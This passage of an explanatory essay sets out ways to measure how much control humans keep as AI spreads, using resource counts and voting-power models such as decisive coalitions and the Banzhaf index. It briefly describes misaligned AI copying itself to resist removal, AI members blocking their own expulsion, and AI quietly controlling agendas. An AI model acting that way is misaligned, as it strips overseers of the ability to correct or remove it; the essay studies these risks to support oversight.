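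A stable human share over a few years does not show that the share is secure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith briefly considers a world in which humans share power with misaligned AI. For example, a system might have made so many copies of itself that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet, so they contain it instead. Carlsmith doubts that this would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power, and its continued presence would give it opportunities. If the human share is constant because AI systems have tried to increase theirs and failed, that is good evidence of human control. If they have not yet tried, the assessor has to work out what would stop them.

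## Counting who holds wealth, income, computing power and force

To work out the human share, an assessor has to decide what to count and when a unit counts as human-controlled. Power has no common unit, so farmland and military brigades cannot be added together. The practical approach is to count each resource separately and report the human share of each.

Most of the raw counts already exist. Central banks and statistical offices publish household wealth and national income. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates who owns AI chips. The International Energy Agency publishes energy supply and use, and land registries record who owns each plot. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Institute for Strategic Studies together publish military spending, troop numbers and weapons. These counts list owners, users or countries,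 but they don't show whether a person or an AI agent decides what happens to the asset, so the assessor must find that out separately.

| Resource | What to count | A unit is human-held if |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Market value of assets, minus debts | people can sell or redirect it without an AI system's cooperation |
| Income | Yearly wages, profits, rents and benefits | it reaches people who choose how to spend it |
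| Computing hardware | Chips, converted to a common measure of performance | people can stop the jobs on it and start others |
| Energy | Electricity and fuel supplied in a year | people decide who gets it in a shortage |
| Land | Area, weighted by value | people can occupy it or change its use |
| Armed force | Troops, weapons and spending | people have to order its use and can call it off |

### Four ways to hold an asset

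People can hold an asset in four ways: by having legal title to it, having a right to its income, directing it day to day, or being able to take it back from whoever directs it. A farmer who owns and works a small farm holds it in all four ways. Large organisations divided these roles among different people long before AI. Shareholders own a company and collect dividends, managers run it, and a board can dismiss the managers. AI agents can easily take over day-to-day direction but can hardly take over legal title at all, so an assessor who counts only title will miss most of the change in control.

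In an invented example, a pension fund holds $100 billion for a million members, and AI agents do most of its trading. Human staff manage $15 billion of buildings. The agents trade $55 billion of shares and bonds, which the trustees could move to another manager within a week. The agents have tied up the remaining $30 billion in long contracts with other companies' agents, and leaving those contracts early would cost half their value. The fund's rules also set aside a tenth of its yearly returns for the agents to spend on data and computing as they choose.

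| Relation | Human share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | 100% | The trustees hold everything on the members' behalf |
| Right to income | 90% | The agents spend the other tenth |
| Day-to-day direction | 15% | People manage only the buildings |
| Ability to take back | 85% | 15 + 55 + half of 30 |

All four figures are correct, but their average of 72.5% doesn't measure anything. The main figure for the share test is the 85% that people can take back, and the assessor should report the 15% beside it in case the agents go rogue.

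The 85% figure depends on a deadline and a price. Within a single day, the trustees might recover very little beyond the buildings. The figure also assumes that they act alone. If every pension fund dismissed its agents in the same week, the funds would compete for the same few human managers and for buyers for the same assets, so each would recover much less. An assessor can't, then, get a national figure by adding up the figures for individual funds.

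Title would not change if the fund let its property staff go and stopped training anyone who could judge a new manager. Direction would fall to zero, and the trustees would find it harder to take anything back. Even at 100%, the "humans" who could act are a handful of trustees, not the million members. The fund's shares also carry votes, but how much those votes decide must be measured separately.

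### Whether an AI system can own property

As of 2026, no country is known to let an AI system own property in its own name. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that an AI system cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because the author is the work's first owner and a machine cannot own property. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

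A company might provide a way round this. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Courts might not accept this, and many US states dissolve a company that stays without members for long. An AI system could control cryptocurrency without a company, because whoever has the key can spend the money, regardless of legal title. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. For now, though, a count of legal title will show that people own everything, and it would probably still show that even as people lost a large amount of control.

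### Income and the use of AI

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US income, the part paid to people for their work, at about 60%. They published this figure in January 2025, so it cannot reflect the AI agents firms have adopted since. A later fall would not by itself mean that workers were poorer, since a smaller share of a much larger output can be worth more. The share could also hold steady while people lost control, because a clerk who approves whatever an AI agent proposes still earns a wage.

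Several years of good pay rises may also be poor evidence that workers' bargaining power is safe. In a simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues draw from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the earlier tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones.

Kulveit and colleagues would like statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, which standard national accounts do not do. When a firm pays for an AI service, the money ends up as wages for the supplier's staff and profits for its shareholders, so the accounts treat it all as human income. Kulveit and colleagues also propose two economic measures that come closer to measuring control, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. In the pension fund, the spending measure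 would include the tenth of returns that the agents spend, which appears in the accounts as an ordinary business cost.

Governments also ask firms whether they use AI, as the US Census Bureau does in a regular business survey. The share of firms that answer yes shows how widely AI has spread, but it can't be used to derive a human share, because it counts a bakery that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot the same as a bank whose AI agents approve loans.

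The Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic (2026), classifies in more detail how people use the company's model Claude. A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, or only sends the result back for changes. It counts as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, learns something or gets feedback.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that users delegated a complete task in 39% of conversations, up from 27%, and that automated use had overtaken augmented use. By November the order had reversed, and Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as augmented and 45% as automated. The trade news site PPC Land gives 53% augmented for February 2026. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegate more, and Anthropic still found automated use dominant among them in January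 2026. PPC Land reports that automated use among these businesses had fallen sharply by February, but attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

People are moving to products in which they delegate more, which suggests that delegation has not levelled off. In June 2026 Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for longer tasks such as programming, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of work. For example, when people produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

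Suppose 45% of chats and 90% of coding sessions are automated. If all use starts as chat and half of it moves to coding sessions, the overall automated share rises from 45% to 67.5%, while the share within chat stays at 45%. An assessor who tracks only chat would miss the whole increase.

Even a complete series would measure delegation, not loss of control. Someone who has Claude translate a letter and then reads the translation has delegated the task but given up very little control. A manager who spends an hour discussing candidates with Claude and hires the one it favours may have given up the decision, even though the conversation would count as augmentation.

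### Chips, energy, land and armed force

Computing hardware has unusually good ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 and warns that its data don't capture every owner. Google alone holds around a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 71% because it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4% between them. The two estimates may count different things.

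The companies that own chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its computing power between its AI laboratory DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers, and that the big owners rent some of the chips they use. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories, though Epoch AI thinks their share may grow a lot within a few years. In 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

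Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* shows why it can be hard to assign computing power to one company. When another company sells access to a developer's models, the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run them, and so can't switch those chips to research. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales and pays for the computing, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and says this choice may change its estimates by around 10–25%.

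These data are good evidence of power concentration, but they don't measure whether people are losing control to AI agents, because every owner on the list is a company that people own. To measure that, an assessor would need to know the fraction of chip time that goes to jobs a person chose or could stop, which none of these datasets includes.

Energy and land may matter most when it is late to act. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2025) that people might live very comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening phase would begin when people had to compete with machines for a basic resource that had become scarce again, perhaps land or energy. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a related argument by the researcher Matthew Barnett that if production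 needs something in fixed supply, such as land, its owners can take an ever larger share of output as everything else multiplies. People who kept their land might then do well, unlike those who sold it early for what seemed a good price. An assessor should therefore track what people pay for housing, food and energy relative to their income, as well as how much land they own.

For armed force, the number of people who would have to agree to use the weapons matters more than the number of weapons. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, soldiers can refuse an order. Replacing an army of 10,000 soldiers with 10,000 drones under one general reduces the number of people who might refuse from 10,000 to one. Both forces are fully human-held, because the general can order the drones to attack and call them back, but most people lose the protection that the soldiers' ability to refuse gave them. The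 assessor should record how many people could refuse beside the number of weapons.

### Trackers

A few groups have begun to collect such figures. The dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. Its stated motivation is gradual disempowerment. It has three key indicators and a news feed, but all of these were still loading in a copy saved in May 2026. Anyone relying on the dashboard would need to check first that the live site gives dated values.

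The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index appears to be less advanced. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying to make one with others. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, covering the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence in 2030, and threats to American democracy. The disempowerment index was not among them, though its makers could publish it elsewhere.

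*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Turan co-wrote, comes closest to a design for such an index with its list of proposed measures. Besides the economic measures, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely read or watched material is made by people rather than AI systems, how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Duvenaud says such an index is hard to build because someone has to define what it means for a group to want something, and then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

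Related trackers were built for other purposes. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, whose forecasts include a possible fall in overall employment by 2035 and differ strikingly from official projections. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape the AI industry, which is more relevant to power concentration than to the human share. The Metaculus index on the spread of AI concerns how quickly society will adopt the technology, and it would rise whether people were gaining or losing control.

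### Why using AI is not the same as losing control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes many proposed measures for not separating uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone lets AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will be glad of the help.

Two hospitals could have the same adoption rate, with AI drafting 80% of the letters that patients take home, but differ in how much control doctors have over the letters. In one, the doctors wrote the system's instructions, they often change its drafts, and they could go back to writing the letters themselves tomorrow. In the other, an insurer chose the system, the doctors sign whatever it produces, and nobody hired in the past five years has written a letter alone.

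The essay suggests several ways to tell the two apart. Researchers can interview users about whether they feel less in control, and check whether they can predict what the system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power over the result than one who keeps prompting an image generator and picks from what comes out. A reader's comment adds the example of the piano, which lets people compose music they could hardly produce with their voices alone. The essay also proposes formally measuring what people can bring about, and planting faulty cases to see whether human reviewers catch them.

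Self-reports are the easiest of these to collect. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their use of the product. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and autonomy. They were more likely than others to say AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely to say they were learning more. This counts against assuming that heavy delegation makes people feel powerless. But the respondents were frequent users who chose to answer, and around 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic accepts that users may still be losing skills, since people can lose a skill while reporting that they are learning more.

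Interviews can reveal changes that surveys and adoption rates would not. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers talked to people at 58 companies that use Claude. They heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. A company that has done this may find it hard to go back, because it has changed the jobs and has fewer new people learning them. Drago and Laine predicted that firms would first stop hiring beginners, because that saves money without the trouble of firing anyone, and that AI would then move up the company. The interviews are consistent with the first step but don't show whether the later ones will follow. The companies were also customers of Anthropic, which ran the study.

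*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio is another measure of adoption, and employees could still have excellent control over the agents. The paper also reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. This finding is much more informative about control, because it shows that people can check only part of the work in practice. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and whether they keep control now depends partly on how good those tools are.

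An assessor can make any adoption figure more useful by adding three facts about the same activity: who set the system's goals, how often people change or reject its output, and how long they would need before they could do the work without it. In the first hospital, the doctors set the goals, often change the drafts, and could take over immediately. In the second, an outsider set the goals, the doctors change nothing, and they might need years to take over.

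### Whether owning capital protects people

Wiblin put the argument to Duvenaud that if humans own and operate all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to humans, making them richer and in a sense more empowered than ever. People would live on dividends instead of wages, as many retired people already do.

Duvenaud replied with two examples of groups that owned a great deal but still lost out. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution and could see the new industries growing, but mostly missed out on the wealth those industries created. Kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads with very little freedom to act. In Duvenaud's scenario, people would own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without producing anything in it or deciding how it runs. He thinks it is unclear whether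 anyone would keep respecting their property rights.

His examples show two kinds of loss, neither caused mainly by theft. The aristocrats' share shrank because the new wealth belonged to other people. Suppose people own 90 units of an economy worth 100, then a new industry worth 9,900 appears and they own 1% of it. They now have 189 units, more than twice what they had, but their share has fallen from 90% to 1.9%. If they had owned half of the new industry, they would have kept just over 50%. An assessor can measure whether people own enough of the new capital by counting household holdings in AI developers, chip makers and data centres. The kings kept their titles but stopped directing affairs day to day and, in Duvenaud's telling, lost all but a very small part of the surplus.

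Owners could also have their property seized outright. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land while the rest of society comes to see this as criminally wasteful, because the same energy and sunlight could support millions of artificial minds that others consider more deserving. The family would have a title deed but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, labour or military service. On this view, people who lose their political leverage eventually lose their property too, because property rights depend on that leverage.

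Those who expect property rights to hold can answer that machines that own property would need those rights too. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) studies a future economy run by computer copies of human minds. Hanson, an economist, argued that these minds would hesitate to seize human property because they would rely on the same laws and financial institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Duvenaud concedes that keeping humans alive might be very cheap and that people might collect a small rent forever, and he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument.

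The dispute is about whether a society could strip humans of their property without making everyone else's less secure. History suggests that it could. American courts enforced contracts among settlers while Native American nations were losing most of their land, and this did not make the settlers' property less secure. That required a clear line between the two groups, and the line between humans and AI systems would be at least as clear. Much of the value of people's property titles would then depend on who ran the courts and the police. The titles would be worth a lot if people still ran them, but if AI agents did, their value would depend on what those agents chose to enforce.

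Drago and Laine worry about the opposite outcome, in which property rights hold. Once capital and control over AI matter far more than talent or effort, the people who have them at the start could keep their position permanently, and no one else could move up. States and companies would also have less reason to invest in ordinary people, as in today's rentier states.

People who own little besides their ability to work are badly placed in both cases. They could press governments for a share of the proceeds, but Duvenaud expects that to set them against each other, since if the total is fixed, whatever one person gets is unavailable to others. He adds that they could also press together for a larger total. To assess how far ownership protects people, an assessor should therefore report the typical household's holdings of AI-related capital alongside total holdings, and record whether human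 judges and police would enforce the household's claims.

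## Measuring who decides when people and AI systems decide together

The pension fund's shares carry votes at company meetings, but we can't tell from the fund's wealth how much those votes decide. A shareholder with 49% of the votes decides nothing in a majority vote if one other shareholder has 51%. Likewise, whenever people and AI systems decide something together, their shares of the votes are a poor guide to who gets their way.

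In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to measure who decides when people and AI systems make decisions together. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, to track how people could lose their say. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use the same theory in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* to study how a society could jointly control its AI systems.

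### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose members, when they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four members are also decisive, but their coalition isn't minimal because three of them would be enough. There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five, so the committee has 10 minimal decisive coalitions.

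Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed among the possible groups, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the committee, every group of three or more can decide, the minimal coalitions have three members, and all the members are human.

Two AI systems now join the committee, with one vote each. The committee has seven members and a majority is four, so every group of four is a minimal coalition.

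| Members of the coalition | Ways to choose them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 4 of 5 people | 5 |
| 3 people and 1 AI system | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| 2 people and both AI systems | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Total | | 35 |

Suppose two AI systems join a group of five people that decides by majority, and each member has one vote. Any four members can now pass a motion, but only 5 of the 35 possible groups of four are all human. To pass a motion without AI support, people need four of their five votes instead of three. With the support of both AI systems, two people are enough.

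The fall from 10 out of 10 to 5 out of 35 looks worse than it is. If two more people had joined instead, still only 5 of the 35 coalitions would have been drawn entirely from the original five. An assessor therefore also needs to know how often each member's vote changes the outcome.

### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf power index measures each member's power to change the result of a vote. It is named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who showed in 1965 that three of the six members of a county board in New York State could never change a result with their votes. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition wins with that member's votes and loses without them. The index counts the coalitions to which each member is critical and divides that number by the sum of the counts for all members.

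Suppose both AI members run on the same model and always vote the same way. They then act as one member with two votes.

1. The AI bloc is critical when two or three people are on its side, because those people have too few votes alone and enough with the bloc. There are 10 ways to choose two people and 10 ways to choose three, so the bloc is critical 20 times.
2. A person is critical when the others on the same side have exactly three votes. They could be three of the other four people (4 ways), or the bloc and one other person (4 ways). Each person is therefore critical 8 times.
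3. The five people are critical 5 × 8 = 40 times between them, and the total for all members is 60.
4. The bloc has 20/60, or a third, of the power. Each person has 8/60, or about 13%.

The two AI systems, voting as a bloc, hold a third of the power with two sevenths of the votes. If they voted independently, all seven members would have equal power, and the AI systems' combined share would be only two sevenths. The advantage of voting together grows quickly as more AI members join.

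| AI members | Votes needed | AI share of votes | AI share of power | All-human minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 17% | 17% | 5 of 15 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 29% | 33% | 5 of 15 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 38% | 50% | 1 of 11 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 44% | 75% | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 50% | 86% | 0 of 5 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 55% | 100% | 0 of 1 |

This table treats the bloc as a single member, so two AI members give 15 minimal coalitions rather than 35. If the two AI systems always vote together, no coalition can include only one of them.

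Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to show when the loss of human agency speeds up. The table shows why this is useful. Increasing the number of AI members from two to four raises their share of the votes by 16 percentage points but their share of the power by 42.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is a serious limitation. If four of the five people always agreed, they would win every vote and a bloc of two would have no influence. An assessor with a voting record can check how often the AI votes changed the result. Calculating the index for large groups also takes a lot of computation, since each new member doubles the number of possible coalitions and 20 members can form over a million. Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, say this becomes a burden at about 10 members, and they trained a neural network to estimate the index instead.

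### Three pathways

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce people's say: human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and AI agenda control.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the five committee members leave because software now does their work, and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The coalitions that can decide are still entirely human, but they are smaller. *Disenfranchisement* has a narrower meaning here than it does for Bales, who uses it to discuss influence over civilisation as a whole.

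AI enfranchisement means that AI systems join the groups that make decisions. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, did this in October 2025, when it announced SKAI, an AI board member with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025). The fund's *Board of Directors* web page lists seven people and SKAI. If a decision needs five of the eight votes, 56 minimal coalitions of five members can pass it, and 21 of these are all human. SKAI then has an eighth of the power.

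It is unclear whether SKAI has changed any decision. The government's account of SKAI's first meeting describes it reporting that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75%, but doesn't mention it voting (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

Some designs combine both pathways. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes gradually automating a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which members usually vote with digital tokens and software on a blockchain carries out the rules. In the last stage, AI agents simulate the groups with a stake in a proposal and score it against weighted criteria. Their combined score is the final decision, with no human oversight. Nobody would vote, though whoever chose the criteria and weights would still have some influence.

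### Agenda control

AI systems can also decide which options reach the people who vote. In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about options an AI system has left out.

For example, a hospital committee of five people has money for one of three plans, and its members rank the plans as follows.

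| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Nurses | Scanner | New ward |
| Two people | Scanner | New ward | Nurses |
| One person | New ward | Nurses | Scanner |

A committee of five must choose between hiring nurses, buying a scanner and building a new ward. In a vote between two plans, the nurses beat the scanner by 3 to 2, the scanner beats the ward by 4 to 1, and the ward beats the nurses by 3 to 2, so each plan loses to one of the others. An AI system prepares a shortlist of two plans for the committee. If it lists the nurses and the scanner, the nurses win. If it lists the scanner and the ward, the scanner wins, and if it lists the ward and the nurses, the ward wins. The AI system can therefore decide the result by choosing the shortlist, even though people cast all the votes and count them honestly.

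Voting on all three plans would not necessarily help. If the committee votes between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the plan introduced last always wins, so an AI system that sets the order can choose the result.

To be sure of getting the nurses, their supporters need the AI system to put nurses on the shortlist and three people to vote for them. The whole procedure still has 10 minimal coalitions that can secure the plan, but each now includes the AI system. An assessor who looks only at the final vote will find 10 minimal coalitions, all human, and wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

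The Banzhaf index can also cover the whole procedure. The AI system is critical to each of the 16 possible groups of three or more people, and each person is critical to 6 of them. The AI system therefore has 16/(16 + 30), or about 35%, of the power to secure a given plan, even though it has no vote. This share is slightly larger than the one the two AI members had when they voted as a bloc.

If one plan would beat each of the others, the committee can protect itself by letting any member add an option. This works only if someone knows about the missing plan. It doesn't work when every plan would lose to some other plan, because whoever adds the last option then has the advantage.

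Real systems already do some of this sorting. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points out that a human reviewer often comes last and sees only results that earlier objectives and constraints have shaped. One of his examples is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system produces risk scores to help screen child welfare cases. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that an AI system that sets voting weights or prioritises proposals in a DAO could concentrate influence if the community doesn't oversee its development. To measure agenda control, an assessor needs a record of the options the AI system removed or ranked low. People can then review a sample of those options, or draw up some shortlists without the system and compare them with the system's shortlists.

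### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee reaches this state when six AI members vote as a bloc.

This structure also appears in one of the best-known results in social choice theory, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Arrow proved that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions:

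- The method works whatever preferences people have.
- It produces a consistent ranking, so if the group ranks x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how its members rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

We can prove this using decisive coalitions. By the third condition, everyone together is decisive. Take any decisive coalition with at least two members, split it into parts A and B, and suppose people have these preferences.

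| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | x, then y, then z |
| B | y, then z, then x |
| Everyone else | z, then x, then y |

A and B both prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. If the group also ranks y above x, B prevails against everyone else, because only B prefers y to x. Otherwise the group ranks x at least level with y and therefore above z, and A prevails against everyone else. In either case, the other conditions extend the winning part's power from that one pair of options to every pair, which makes it a smaller decisive coalition. Repeating the step eventually leaves a coalition of one person, who is a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) also notes in a similar framework for combining beliefs.

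A method that meets the first four conditions is therefore already in the end state. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a related result for groups that may have inconsistent ties. In that case a single group decides whenever its members agree, and each member has a veto. Gibbard's result is closer to Moon and Boudreaux's end state, in which the coalition can have several members.

Arrow's theorem is about rules, not how they change, so none of this means that committees drift towards the end state. Majority voting has no dictator because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, as the hospital committee's circle shows. This inconsistency is also why the agenda-setter has so much power.

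An end state with a single minimal coalition can reflect a loss of human control, a concentration of power or a cautious voting rule, and the assessor has to look at who is in the coalition to tell which. A committee that requires unanimity has a single minimal coalition made up of all its members, and a firm with one human owner has one made up of the owner alone.

Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave an end state in which AI systems are in control. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

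In the committee, people lose the power to reverse the change before AI members can decide alone. Suppose the committee chooses its members by the same majority vote it uses for other decisions. With four AI members, the five people hold five of the nine votes and can still expel the AI members if all five agree. With five AI members, the people need six votes and have only five. The AI members can then block their own removal, though they can't yet decide anything alone. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, calls a voting rule self-maintaining if no vote under that rule can replace it with another. An assessor should therefore watch for when the number of all-human minimal coalitions falls to zero, and not wait until AI systems can decide alone. This point may be one of the tipping points that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find. *AI Researchers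 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats that priority for military AI.

The loss may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to ever restore it. If a parliament created the committee and can abolish it, people can still regain their influence, as long as they still control the parliament.

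### Influence without a vote

The model is most precise when a fixed set of members votes under known rules, but much influence works outside such votes. An adviser has no vote, so counting votes gives it no power. For example, an Abu Dhabi investment company appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer, according to Fergana News.

An AI system can have more influence over a committee's decisions by advising its members than by voting. Suppose that each of the five people on the committee follows an AI adviser half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Each person then votes the adviser's way 75% of the time, and the adviser's side wins about 90% of the time. If the adviser instead had two votes of its own and the five people all voted by coin toss, its side would win 81% of the time.

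More people can also come to follow a system's advice as they use it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, the people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Checking at launch that no single answer can do much harm would miss this growing reliance, so an assessor needs to repeat the measurement.

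Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles. These figures are fairly easy to collect, but a low override rate is hard to interpret. It could mean that the advice is good or that officials approve it without checking. Trials with planted errors can help distinguish the two. To include advice in the model, the assessor would have to estimate how often each person would have voted differently without it.

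### Who counts as a member

Formal votes can also hide who really decides. Fergana News quotes the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko, who stresses that SKAI has only one vote and that people will write its prompts in secret. If he is right, SKAI may add to the power of whoever writes them. If, for example, one director wrote the prompts and SKAI always voted with that director, the director would have 28% of the power and each of the other six people would have 12%. An outsider would still see eight members with one vote each. The human members are also unlikely to be equals in practice, because the prime minister chairs the board and the government is the fund's only shareholder.

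The legal validity of SKAI's vote might also be uncertain. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* explains that a director who voted against a decision can challenge it if the board broke the procedures in company law or the fund's charter. If a court ruled that software could not be a director, SKAI's vote might not count in the close decisions where it would matter.

Counting members is also harder when AI systems are easy to copy. A company could run 100 copies of one model, each with its own vote, and an assessor would have to decide whether to count them as 100 members or one. The Banzhaf calculation suggests looking at how they vote, so copies that always agree count as a bloc even if they are registered as separate members.

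A membership list can also be misleading when most members don't vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of research on AI agents and blockchains, reports that participation in DAO votes averages 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters control 76.2% of the voting power. If 1,000 people have one vote each and 63 of them use it, a bloc of 64 AI votes wins every time with 6% of all the votes. The assessor should base the calculation on the people who vote, and also record how many others could vote if something alarmed them.

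### Comparing different domains

Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to many kinds of decision and allow comparisons between domains, but the raw numbers are hard to compare. A board of eight has 56 minimal coalitions, while a parliament of 101 has more than 10²⁹. Shares of power are easier to compare, but they don't reflect what is at stake. An AI system with half the power over a school's lunch menu and none over an army isn't equivalent to one with the reverse, even though their average shares are the same.

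Some domains have no decisive coalition, meaning no fixed group that can settle the outcome whatever everyone else does. The price of wheat is an example. Spending and ownership are better measures of this kind of economic influence. In other domains a coalition of one is normal, as when a manager sets the weekly rota. Assessors should therefore compare each domain mainly with its own past, and check whether the same coalition is becoming decisive in many domains at once.

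### Minimum levels of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They want each threshold to reflect how much legitimacy and reversibility the domain needs. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on AI risk, could measure the composition of coalitions alongside reliability and security.

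The wording of a threshold makes a large difference. A rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one person would allow five AI members on the committee, but the five people could then decide nothing without AI support. A rule that people must always be able to decide alone would allow four AI members, but those four and one person could outvote the other four people. The committee could instead require a majority of the people, at least three of the five, as well as a majority of all members. With two AI members, this would reduce the AI bloc's share of the power from a third to a sixth.

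A limit on AI votes is simpler but less reliable. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes keeping AI agents' voting power in a DAO below a set fraction of the total, and notes that no current DAO enforces such a limit. Under a 45% limit, the committee could still admit four AI members, who would have 75% of the power if they voted together.

To apply any of these rules, an organisation needs to list the decisions they cover and record who voted, how they voted and which options AI systems removed before the vote. It also needs to test whether its AI members vote alike on the same cases, and to let an auditor see those members' instructions. Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to benchmark their ability to restore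 human decision-making, which requires separate trials.

Where people are too slow to vote on every action, as on an electricity grid, the threshold can still apply to the decisions that set the AI system's limits, renew its authority or replace it.

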